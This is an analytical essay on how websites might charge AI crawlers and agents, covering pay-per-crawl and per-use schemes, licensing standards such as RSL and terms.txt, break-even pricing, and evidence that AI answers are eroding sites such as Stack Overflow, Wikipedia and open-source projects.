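A small site can't expect OpenAI to negotiate a contract over one dehumidifier review, but it could set a price and let software collect the money. Cloudflare began a private trial of this idea, called pay per crawl, in July 2025. It relies on a reply code, "402 Payment Required", that the web's designers reserved decades ago and hardly anyone used. As Cloudflare describes the system, a sale goes roughly like this:

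1. The site's owner sets a price and chooses which crawlers to admit free, charge or block.
2. A crawler requests the review. If the request contains no offer to pay, Cloudflare answers with code 402 and the price.
3. The crawler repeats the request and agrees to pay. Cloudflare sends the page with code 200, the usual sign of success.
4. Cloudflare bills the AI company and pays the site.

At first, each site using Cloudflare's payment system could set only one price for all its pages. Owners can now vary the price by content, with a minimum of a tenth of a cent, according to Rijo. They can check every charge against their own logs. But in November 2026 the system was still in a closed trial, and Cloudflare had not named any crawler that pays through it or disclosed what share of the payments it keeps.

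A site can also charge without joining the trial. A payment method called x402 uses the same reply code and usually settles in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows the dollar. In *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page*, Mohanadasan (2026) set up such a charge and watched Claude pay it. However, a test by the site's own owner is little evidence of how many other people's agents would pay.

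### What a fetch should cost

Suppose the owner of the review site wants a price that exactly covers what the site loses when an AI company fetches the review. The break-even price is:

price = k × d × r + c

Here k is the number of answers the company serves from one fetch, d is the share of those answers that replace a human visit, r is the advertising revenue per visit, and c is the cost of serving the page. With the invented figures k = 10, d = 0.3, r = $0.02 and c = $0.0001, this gives:

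10 × 0.3 × $0.02 + $0.0001 = $0.0601

The site would need to charge about 6 cents. If the company fetched the page again for every answer, the price would fall to about 0.6 cents. Mohanadasan's charge of one cent would cover one such answer but not two. At Cloudflare's minimum price, a site would break even on one answer only if at most 4.5% of answers replaced a visit.

The owner can't work out k, because the site's log records fetches and not answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reuse stored pages for other customers, as Chen and colleagues found. An AI company can also change k once it knows the price. Suppose people ask 10,000 questions a month that an assistant answers from the review, including at least one every hour. With the same d and r, the site loses 3,000 visits worth $60, however often the company fetches the page. The price it needs depends on how long the company keeps each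 copy:

| When the company fetches a new copy | Fetches in 30 days | Answers per fetch | Break-even price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For every question | 10,000 | 1 | 0.6 cents |
| Every hour | 720 | About 14 | 8 cents |
| Every day | 30 | About 333 | $2.00 |

A higher price per crawl gives the company a reason to keep copies longer, which raises the price the site needs. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent sites, told Digiday that pay per crawl would make AI companies "crawl far less". Less crawling would reduce the site's server load but wouldn't bring back its readers. The site's terms could forbid the company from storing copies, but the site would have trouble finding out whether the company complied.

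The value of d is also uncertain. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, a Google summary reduced clicks to all outside sites combined by about 0.23 per search, so 0.3 for a single page would be too high for summaries. An agent that completes a purchase might replace more visits than a summary does.

### Paying when an answer uses the page

Dividing the break-even price by k gives the amount the site needs per answer, d × r + c/k. With the invented figures this is about 0.6 cents whether k is 1 or 10. A site paid per answer therefore doesn't have to guess how long an AI company keeps its copies.

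Cloudflare moved in this direction in July 2026 with Pay Per Use. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, explains that a page might be "crawled once and then cited in thousands of answers", or crawled repeatedly and never used. In the version that Cloudflare is testing with the AI search company Ceramic.ai:

1. A site opts in through Cloudflare.
2. Ceramic pays the site when one of its pages appears in Ceramic's search results.
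3. The site receives a report of the queries, the pages and excerpts that appeared, and their average position in the results.

In another version, an agent using You.com pays on demand for a piece of premium content. Conroy calls the whole scheme an experiment, and neither partner has an audience close to ChatGPT's. The site also has to trust the buyer more than under pay per crawl, because Ceramic itself reports what it owes.

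Google is testing a similar idea with many more users. A publisher that joins its AI contribution pilot can see its monthly earnings in a new panel in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. Google decides whether the publisher's content contributed "significantly" to answers in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. The panel doesn't show how Google calculated the earnings, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). The pilot excludes pages that only confirm a fact or that Google links to after it has generated the answer, according to the Google help page quoted in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026). The pilot is a change of position for Google, which had been unwilling to treat AI Overviews as a use of journalism that it should pay for, according to Digiday's *Google has drawn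 its AI payment lines*.

Publishers can also sell access as a group. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective in November 2026. Payments depend on how much content an AI product uses, how the product uses it and whether it credits the publisher, according to an extract republished by Deck (2026). An article used only to check a fact may earn less.

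In Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?*, Bannister compares payment by value to music royalties. One weakness of the comparison is that anyone with a radio can hear which songs a station plays, but an AI company gives most of its answers in private, so a publisher can't easily count them.

### RSL and terms.txt

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a site state its price in robots.txt instead of in one company's dashboard. It works roughly as follows:

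1. The site adds licence terms that software can read. It may ask for nothing, for credit, for a subscription, or for a fee per crawl or per answer.
2. A bot reads the terms before it collects any pages.
3. Its operator meets the terms or leaves the pages alone.

The first full version of the standard came out in December 2025. According to the RSL Collective (2025), the nonprofit behind it, more than 1,500 organisations endorse the standard, including the Associated Press, *The Guardian* and Stack Overflow. Endorsement costs a publisher nothing, so the figure doesn't show whether any AI company has paid. The third step also depends entirely on the operator. AI companies can still avoid paying unless the law or industry practice changes, as EMARKETER's *Usage-based deals could reshape AI content monetization models* points out about usage fees in general.

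In September 2026 Chowdhury proposed a file called terms.txt, with a procedure that lets a site's own server enforce it. The dehumidifier site's file might contain:

```
Path: /reviews/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: search allow use=reference
Purpose: agent charge 0.006 USD/request
Purpose: archive allow use=full
Purpose: train-ai deny
```

An agent would then buy the review like this:

1. It reads the file and sends a request signed with Web Bot Auth, which proves who operates it. The signature also covers its stated purpose, here "agent".
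2. If the request contains no payment, the server replies with code 402, the price and the terms.
3. The agent gets a voucher from a payment service and sends it with a new request.
4. The server checks the signature, the purpose and whether anyone has already spent the voucher. It then sends the page with a signed receipt and records the receipt in a log that is hard to alter unnoticed.

The receipt proves that the site delivered the page under those terms. It can't show what the company did with the page afterwards, and Chowdhury accepts that only a contract can govern that. But if a company said it would quote an excerpt and then reproduced the whole review, the site would have signed evidence of the broken promise.

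The second line of the file is a bigger problem for the owner. Ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, so a site that wants human readers has to allow unsigned visits. An agent that poses as Chrome then reads the review for free, while one that signs pays 0.6 cents. Chowdhury replies that only signed agents can get receipts, buy paid pages or use a customer's subscription. Those are good reasons to sign at a newspaper with a paywall but matter much less for a free review.

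terms.txt exists only as a prototype of about 600 lines of code. Chowdhury suggests that a large publisher could find out within a year whether published terms change how AI companies behave. The main schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Who sets the price | What the buyer pays for | How the site can check | Adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiated licence | Both sides | Agreed uses, often for several years | Whatever the contract provides | More than 50 major deals in a year |
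| Pay per crawl | The site | Each fetch | Its own log | Closed trial |
| Pay Per Use with Ceramic | Set by Ceramic's payment model | Each appearance in search results | Ceramic's reports | Experiment |
| Google's pilot | Google | A significant contribution to answers | A monthly total | About 100 publishers |
| RSL | The site | A crawl, an answer or a subscription | No check in the file itself | 1,500 endorsements, payments unknown |
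| terms.txt | The site, by page and purpose | Each request | Signed receipts for delivery | Prototype |

The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, expects several payment models to coexist.

### What sites have earned

No publisher seems to have disclosed its income from per-request charges. The nearest figure comes from TollBit, a company that sends AI bots to a paywall where each site sets its own rates. Its chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, said in spring 2026 that nearly 20% of its almost 7,000 publisher sites had made money from the paywall. Those sites earned between hundreds and tens of thousands of dollars a month, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post’s Arc XP adds TollBit to help publishers make money*. Panigrahi didn't give the median or compare these earnings with the sites' advertising revenue.

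TollBit's *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free* reports that the company detected more than 22 billion AI scrapes in the first half of 2026 and directed 2.6 billion bots to the paywall, but doesn't say how many of them paid. *Publishers urged to embrace future where bot readers provide majority of revenue* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that TollBit's co-founder Olivia Joslin expects bots to become publishers' main source of revenue, but conceded that this income is "not going to make their year".

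TollBit's traffic figures suggest that the income is small because AI bots make few visits compared with people. At the end of 2025, its sites had one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits. If each human visit earned two cents, AI companies would have to pay 62 cents per bot visit to match a site's advertising income. To make up for a loss of 15% of human visits, they would have to pay about 11 cents. Cloudflare's minimum price would bring in less than 0.2% of the advertising income.

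Google's pilot pays similarly small amounts to many participants. About 100 publishers take part, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Several small and midsize publishers told its reporters that the payments equaled less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. Some smaller sites had earned under $1,000 in several months. But one publisher had received $50,000 to $60,000 since joining a few months earlier, and an early participant was earning more than $1 million a year. If Google's summaries reduced a site's advertising revenue by 1%, a payment of less than 0.1% of that revenue would replace less than a tenth of the loss.

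### When another page will do

The break-even price applies only if a site keeps its readers when it refuses to sell, and often it won't. If the dehumidifier site asks for 6 cents, the assistant may answer from a rival's review instead, and the shopper still has no reason to visit. The site loses the reader either way, so it gains by accepting anything above the 0.01 cents it costs to serve the page. Its rivals face the same choice. EMARKETER warns that AI companies may favour the cheapest sources and start a price war. A rival could also read the review once and publish its noise measurements more cheaply, since copyright doesn't protect facts.

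In Tobitt's interview, Panigrahi said that pages that are hard to replace command higher prices. These include local news, specialist business reports, and pages that are fresh, behind a paywall or from a trusted name. A publisher that puts out 40 articles a day about Donald Trump may do badly because a bot needs only a few of the many similar articles. Panigrahi sells access to publishers' pages, but publishers in Google's pilot describe a similar pattern. *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that anime and gaming, which have keen audiences and less competing coverage, tend to earn more.

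The dehumidifier site could charge more for its own noise tests than for the makers' specifications, which any site can copy. That advantage lasts only until someone else repeats the tests or republishes the results. A newspaper that is first to report a story loses the same advantage within hours.

### Small sites and large buyers

Even with a unique page, a small site doesn't have much bargaining power over an AI company, because the company answers millions of other questions. OpenAI would notice if every News Corp title withdrew, but most of its users wouldn't complain if it lost one dehumidifier review. The review's owner also can't afford a lawyer to negotiate over a few hundred dollars.

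Collective licences are the best reply to this objection. If most sites that test household appliances sold access together, an AI company couldn't play one off against another. Marketplaces such as TollBit give small sites data on which bots visit and a simple way to charge them. Brookings, a think tank, considers these tools a meaningful improvement on secret one-to-one deals. But it warns that most of the start-ups depend on venture capital, and that they could be bought by the large technology companies they are meant to protect publishers from.

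A US appeals court strengthened publishers' position on AI training in September 2026. It upheld a ruling that an AI company's copying to build its training data was not fair use, the copyright exception that allows some copying without permission (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, 2026). The ruling helps publishers less against a browsing agent that reads a page and passes on a few facts.

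Abu-Fadel also reports that Britain's competition authority has required Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features while still appearing in ordinary search results. Publishers can therefore withhold content that Google wants, though a small site gains little from withdrawing alone.

### The cost of many small payments

Axios' *Google's publisher salvo* (2025) notes that very small payments have struggled to catch on in the United States. Even if an agent decides which pages are worth buying, a card company's fixed fee can exceed the price of a page. Cloudflare can reduce that cost by combining many charges into one bill. The extra computing takes little time, at most 0.65 milliseconds per request in Chowdhury's prototype.

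Making deals with thousands of sites is harder. Joslin told Tobitt that a five-person start-up can't negotiate with every publisher, and that publishers don't want to spend time on such a small customer. A standard price list would help both. But *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* argues that access costs will probably burden smaller and newer AI developers most, since larger companies have already collected much of what they need.

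The total bill could also be a problem if AI companies pay for every page their assistants read. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 300 questions, and the assistant reads ten pages for each. At one cent a page, the company would owe publishers $30 a month for this subscriber. Replacing the advertising revenue that publishers lose would cost much less, because the subscriber would never have opened ten pages per question. If each question replaces 0.3 human visits, and each visit earns $0.02 from advertising, publishers lose 300 × 0.3 × $0.02 = $1.80 a month, which the company could easily afford.

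AI companies could probably replace the advertising income that websites lose when paying customers ask an AI their questions, if the companies paid for lost visits instead of pages read. Accurate payment would be difficult because when an agent reads ten pages for a customer, nobody knows which of them the customer would have opened. Free users bring in no subscription money, so a company would have to pay for their lost visits from its own advertising or other income.

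### Pages made only to be charged for

A site that charges by the page collects its money before the agent reads the page. Someone could therefore produce thousands of cheap pages with titles that match common questions and charge agents a cent for each. Advertising has long rewarded misleading headlines too, but only when a person chose to click. An agent that opens 15 pages for one task might pay for several useless ones before its user noticed.

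AI companies can defend themselves by capping an agent's spending, refusing to buy from sites that waste its money, or paying for a page only after the agent has used it in an answer. Conroy hopes that payment for use will encourage sites to "keep producing original content worth finding". Some publishers in Google's pilot want to learn how Google's AI values content and adapt their pages to match, according to The Information, as quoted by Schwartz. That could lead them to do more original reporting, or to write whatever the system happens to rate highly.

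Payment for use will encourage original work only if AI companies can recognise which work is original. A site that tests twelve dehumidifiers has to buy or borrow the machines and pay someone to measure them. Another site can invent twelve noise levels in a few minutes. If an AI company pays both sites the same fee when its assistant uses their pages, the site that invented its figures makes the larger profit.

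## Whether agents erode the content they depend on

If inventing noise levels pays better than measuring them, the site that tests dehumidifiers may eventually stop. An agent looking for a quiet machine would then find only the makers' claims and the invented figures. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes how AI could use up its own sources in this way, ending in "an implosion of both the Web and the LLMs" (the language models behind chatbots and agents). Applied to agents, the argument runs:

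1. Agents need fresh pages that people have made.
2. Agents reduce the income or recognition that people get for making those pages.
3. Some of those people write less, or lock their pages away.
4. Agents' answers get worse.

Agents need fresh pages for some tasks. For example, an agent can't find out how loud a new machine is until somebody publishes a measurement. Good evidence shows that AI answers reduce visits to sites, but it mostly concerns Google's summaries. The evidence that people write less is strong for the programming site Stack Overflow and weak elsewhere. Very little research has measured whether AI answers get worse.

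A modest loss of readers can stop an article from being written. An article that costs $500 and earns two cents a visit needs 25,000 visits to pay for itself. If AI answers reduce visits by 15%, articles that would have drawn between 25,000 and about 29,400 visits are no longer worth writing, though more popular ones still are.

### The free-rider problem

AI companies could pay for such an article themselves, since they need it too. Suppose it costs $500 to produce and is worth $200 to each of five companies. The article is worth making, since its total value to them is $1,000, but no single company would pay $500 for something worth $200 to it.

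They could split the cost. If all five pay $100, each gains $100. But once the article is public, a company that paid nothing can read it too and gains $200. If one company drops out, the other four pay $125 each and still gain. If two drop out, the remaining three pay about $167 each and gain about $33. With only two left, each would have to pay $250, more than the article is worth to it, so neither would agree. Every company would therefore like to be one of the two that don't pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

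The publisher can solve it by blocking companies that don't pay. Five licences at $150 each would bring in $750. Blocking works only if those companies can't get around it and no other site republishes the facts. One company might also pay for the whole article itself if it had enough users to make the article worth more than $500 to it.

### A model in which the open web runs out of content

Sylvain Peyronnet turns the erosion argument into mathematics in *When Search Eats the Web*. His model treats the pages that AI can read as a shared resource, like a fishery. An AI search engine keeps a share e of each page's value by answering questions without sending visitors back. Publishers differ in quality, q, which runs from 0 to 1, and each chooses the option that pays more:

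income if open to AI = r × (1 − e) × q

income if closed to AI = w × q − c

Here r is what search visitors bring in per unit of quality, w is what subscriptions and licences bring in, and c is the fixed cost of closing. Peyronnet assumes that r is greater than w, so nobody closes while the engine still sends plenty of visitors.

With the invented figures r = 1, w = 0.6 and c = 0.1, publishers start to close when e passes 0.5. At e = 0.6, a publisher of quality 0.8 earns 0.32 open and 0.38 closed, so it closes. A publisher of quality 0.3 earns 0.12 open and 0.08 closed, so it stays open. The best publishers close first because they have the most to sell elsewhere, while the cost of closing is the same for everyone.

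The amount of readable content, N, then changes at this rate:

change in N = n × N × (1 − N/K) − λ × N

The first part is new content. It depends on n, which is proportional to the open publishers' total income, and slows as N approaches a maximum, K. The second part is content going out of date at the rate λ. Peyronnet assumes that λ rises with e, because publishers switch to content such as live data that an AI can't reuse for long. N settles at K × (1 − λ/n), or at zero if λ is at least as large as n.

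To see what this implies, suppose that quality is spread evenly among publishers, n equals their total income, and λ = 0.1 + 0.1e:

| Share the AI keeps (e) | Publishers still open | n | λ | Content in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | All | 0.50 | 0.10 | 80% of K |
| 0.25 | All | 0.375 | 0.125 | 67% of K |
| 0.50 | All | 0.25 | 0.15 | 40% of K |
| 0.52 | Quality up to 0.83 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 9% of K |
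| 0.60 | Quality up to 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.16 | None |

Peyronnet proves that such a threshold always exists, provided content would survive if the AI kept nothing. Below the threshold, the damage is reversible. A single engine optimized for the long run stays below it, but one optimized only for the best answers today may not. Competition makes this worse because each of m engines takes the full loss from its own restraint but gets only 1/m of the benefit, which is the free-rider problem again. As more long-run engines compete, they approach the threshold, and with enough short-run engines, all of them keep everything.

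The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that only income from search visitors pays for new content, which leaves out Wikipedia's volunteers and manufacturers' manuals. The model also counts a publisher as lost if it closes its content to free crawling, even if it goes on writing and licenses its articles to AI companies. It therefore describes the loss of content that anyone may crawl for free. Peyronnet doesn't estimate e or the threshold from data, so the model can't show how close the web is to collapse.

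Other models produce milder or different results. In *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026), a moderately reliable AI leads content producers to cut their prices. They keep their customers and publish the same content, but earn less. They lose some customers only once the AI becomes more reliable. The paper also argues that AI search mostly removes marginal readers of little value. According to figures it cites from Piano, which collects data from hundreds of publishers' sites, search traffic fell 36% in 2025, total audience 9% and revenue 16%. But if the lost readers had been worth less than average, revenue should have fallen by less than 9%. Instead, revenue per reader fell by about 8%.

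*Market Design for AI* (2026) finds an "originality penalty". Because an AI company prefers representative data, original creators lose more of their incentive than those who follow common trends.

### Stack Overflow

Programmers answer each other's questions in public on Stack Overflow, mostly for recognition. People asked 207,169 questions in March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. In September 2026 they asked 969, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

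The site was already shrinking before ChatGPT. Users complained that moderators closed questions too quickly and that the site was unwelcoming to beginners. But that earlier decline averaged about 7% a year, and at that pace people would still have asked about 82,000 questions in September 2026. A study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues supports the idea that AI caused much of the difference. It found that activity fell about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's launch, relative to similar platforms whose users had limited access to ChatGPT.

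The loss would matter less if people had only stopped asking easy questions, which often already had answers. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions, a random sample of 30 a day. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The most common topics lost share to rarer ones, which had not happened between 2019 and 2022.

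Han and colleagues base their conclusion that more complex knowledge "persists" on percentages of a rapidly shrinking total. They graded questions about the language Python, and if the same shares held for the whole site, advanced questions fell by 86%, from about 16,400 a month to 2,200. That drop includes questions about new tools that a model can't have learned about from older answers.

It is less certain whether AI is driving away the people who answer. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). However, *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites an earlier study that found newer users leaving and experienced ones staying.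 Both findings could be right if the experienced users left later.

Evidence from a sister site for developers who work with the cryptocurrency Ethereum suggests an older cause. Users with at least 10,000 reputation points wrote 53.5% of its accepted answers in 2020 but only 10.9% in 2022, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). ChatGPT came out too late in 2022 to explain that drop.

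Some places where people ask questions have stayed active. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities where people seek information with other communities, and its estimate rules out a fall of more than 3.4% after ChatGPT's launch. People may go to Reddit partly for company, which a chatbot replaces less easily than help with code.

Stack Overflow's old answers still reach programmers through the AI models that learned from them. The company's management says critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge", in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). But a solution someone finds in a private chat doesn't help the next person, and the site's 969 questions a month can't cover much of what is new in programming.

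Browsing agents can't have contributed much to the early decline, because they weren't widely available then. People had begun asking chatbots instead. Coding agents, which write and test programs by themselves, may explain more of the decline since 2025.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that AI summaries have reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by about 5%. Its editors are volunteers, so they lose no pay. But some readers become editors or donors, so a lasting loss of readers could eventually mean fewer of both.

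The evidence about editors is weak so far. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared articles that resemble ChatGPT's own writing with articles that don't. After ChatGPT launched, the similar articles lost views relative to the others. They also seemed to receive fewer edits, particularly the newer articles, but the paper calls that result inconclusive. It adds that editors may react more slowly than readers.

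Other counts don't separate the effect of AI from ordinary changes in interest. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found a slight fall in views of some scientific subjects in the second half of 2024 but did not establish the cause. Research reviewed in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) even suggests that AI makes it easier for new editors to start, while raising the standard others expect of them.

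AI answers are therefore the most likely cause of the lost search visits, but nobody has shown a clear loss of articles or editors. Agents have strained Wikimedia's servers, but the studies of readers and editors don't measure the effect of agents.

### News output and staffing

Zhao and Berman looked for changes in what newspapers published and whom they hired after ChatGPT appeared. They found no fall in job postings for editors and writers, whose share of the newspapers' postings rose, and no faster growth in text. But compared with shopping sites, the newspapers' pages gained 68% more interactive elements and 50% more advertising and tracking components.

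The interactive elements fit Peyronnet's assumption that publishers move towards formats an AI can't easily reproduce, but publishers could also be responding to competition from video and social media. The hiring figures don't rule out job losses. A newspaper can lay off ten reporters and advertise for two, and the editorial share of its job ads will rise if it cuts other hiring faster.

On this evidence from 30 newspapers, chatbots did not visibly reduce newsroom hiring in their first 18 months. Newspapers were already losing direct visits in early 2023, so that earlier decline could explain part of any later cuts. Nobody has linked a fall in news output to browsing agents.

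### Independent sites and open-source projects

Researchers know least about very small sites, such as two-person review sites, because they don't advertise jobs or publish visitor figures. These sites may also be the most exposed. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Padilla and colleagues, which found that people browsed smaller sites less after they began using chatbots. *Towards an Agent-First Web* repeats a report that Chegg, which sells homework help, lost 49% of its traffic. Neither finding shows how much less these sites now publish.

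Open-source software offers the closest evidence about agents. Its makers give the code away, and many earn a living from site visitors who pay for support or extra features. A coding agent can choose and install the software without its user seeing the site. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to Tailwind CSS, a tool for designing web pages. Its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue close to 80%, although Tailwind was more popular than ever.

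The erosion argument predicts this combination of rising use and falling income. But revenue fell twice as much as visits, so lost visits may not fully explain the decline. AI can also write many of the things a company like this sells, which would reduce sales even if every visitor returned.

Koren and colleagues modelled the wider effect. If makers earn money only from people who deal with them directly, more use of agents leads to fewer projects, lower average quality and worse outcomes for users, even though agents make programming cheaper. The result reverses if only professional developers use AI and end users still deal directly with the makers, because cheaper development then leads to more and better projects. Similarly, agents that make purchases might ruin sites that earn their money from visits but not those that earn it from sales.

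### Pages that exist but are closed to AI

A publisher that blocks AI companies may still employ as many reporters as before, and human readers may notice no change. AI companies can regain access to its articles by buying a licence. If the publisher produces fewer articles, however, human readers are affected too, and a licence cannot supply the missing articles.

At first, websites moved quickly to restrict AI crawlers. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, examined 14,000 web domains whose pages appear in three widely used collections of AI training text, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In April 2023, almost none of the text came from sites that restricted AI crawlers in robots.txt. A year later, Chowdhury reports, the restrictions covered more than 5% of the text overall and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained domains. Terms of service restricted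 45% of C4 and often contradicted the same sites' robots.txt files.

Later counts suggest that restrictions on AI crawlers have not spread evenly. Mehri and colleagues found that 18 of 569 start-ups (3.2%) blocked a training crawler in October 2026 and only three blocked an AI search crawler, but start-ups are a poor guide to what publishers do. Mehri and colleagues also cite a study of popular sites by Liu and colleagues, which found that restrictions surged and then grew more slowly, while a small but growing number of sites explicitly invited AI crawlers. Some of the newspapers that Zhao and Berman studied removed their blocks in 2024.

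AI is the main cause of these restrictions, since many of them name AI crawlers. Site owners imposed most of them in response to AI training rather than browsing agents. Blocks aimed at agents are newer, and Cloudflare's default settings could make them common even if most owners never chose them.

### Whether answers get worse

Blocking would harm agents' answers most if it were mainly good sites that did it, and there are signs of this. According to research cited by Mehri and colleagues, reputable news sites restrict AI bots far more often than sites that spread misinformation.

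*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) measured how much performance a model loses when its makers respect these restrictions. The researchers compared models trained with and without pages from sites that had opted out, and called the difference in performance the "data compliance gap". The gap was close to zero for general knowledge, but they found gaps in knowledge of veracity (roughly, whether a claim is true) and in structural formats. Peyronnet, summarising the evidence, adds that models have less knowledge of specialised fields when major publishers opt out.

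This pattern makes sense because a model can learn the capital of France from countless pages, while a specialist measurement may appear on only one. *Apertus* (2025) describes a working open language model trained without pages from sites that had opted out, but does not measure how much better the model would have been with those pages.

An agent's answers depend on live pages as well as training, and neither project tested what happens when a live page is closed to the agent. If the dehumidifier review blocks an agent, the agent may find an equally good review, rely on a manufacturer's leaflet, or tell the user that it couldn't find any tests. The harm would be greatest if it used the leaflet without telling the user that it wasn't a review.

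### Writing for other reasons, licences and AI's own contributions

The content most at risk from a loss of advertising is independent information that costs money to produce, such as product tests. People rarely volunteer to buy twelve dehumidifiers and test them for a month, and manufacturers have a reason to leave out bad results. Agents would still have plenty to read, because much of the web has never depended on advertising. Wikipedia's editors write without pay, governments publish statistics because the law requires it, and manufacturers want agents to find their specifications.

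Licences could pay for some of the content that agents depend on. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform that pays creators when AI uses their work. In the model, the payments lead people to make more high-value content and raise the platform's profit, so it would have a reason to pay even without a law. Getting five rival AI companies to do the same is harder, because each benefits from content that the others have paid for. The small payments so far suggest that the companies haven't solved this problem.

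AI can also produce new material, and it already writes a growing share of new Wikipedia articles, according to *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026). English Wikipedia allows this only under narrow conditions and lets administrators quickly delete AI-written pages that nobody has reviewed. An article assembled from other pages may be clearer than its sources, but it adds no new observations, and its errors can end up in the next model's training data.

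Programming is more promising, because an agent can test a solution by running it. Stack Overflow has begun testing a service where agents share solutions and check one another's. If it succeeds, it could replace some of the answers that people no longer write. Product tests are harder to replace, because a person has to measure how loud a new dehumidifier is before an agent can find out.
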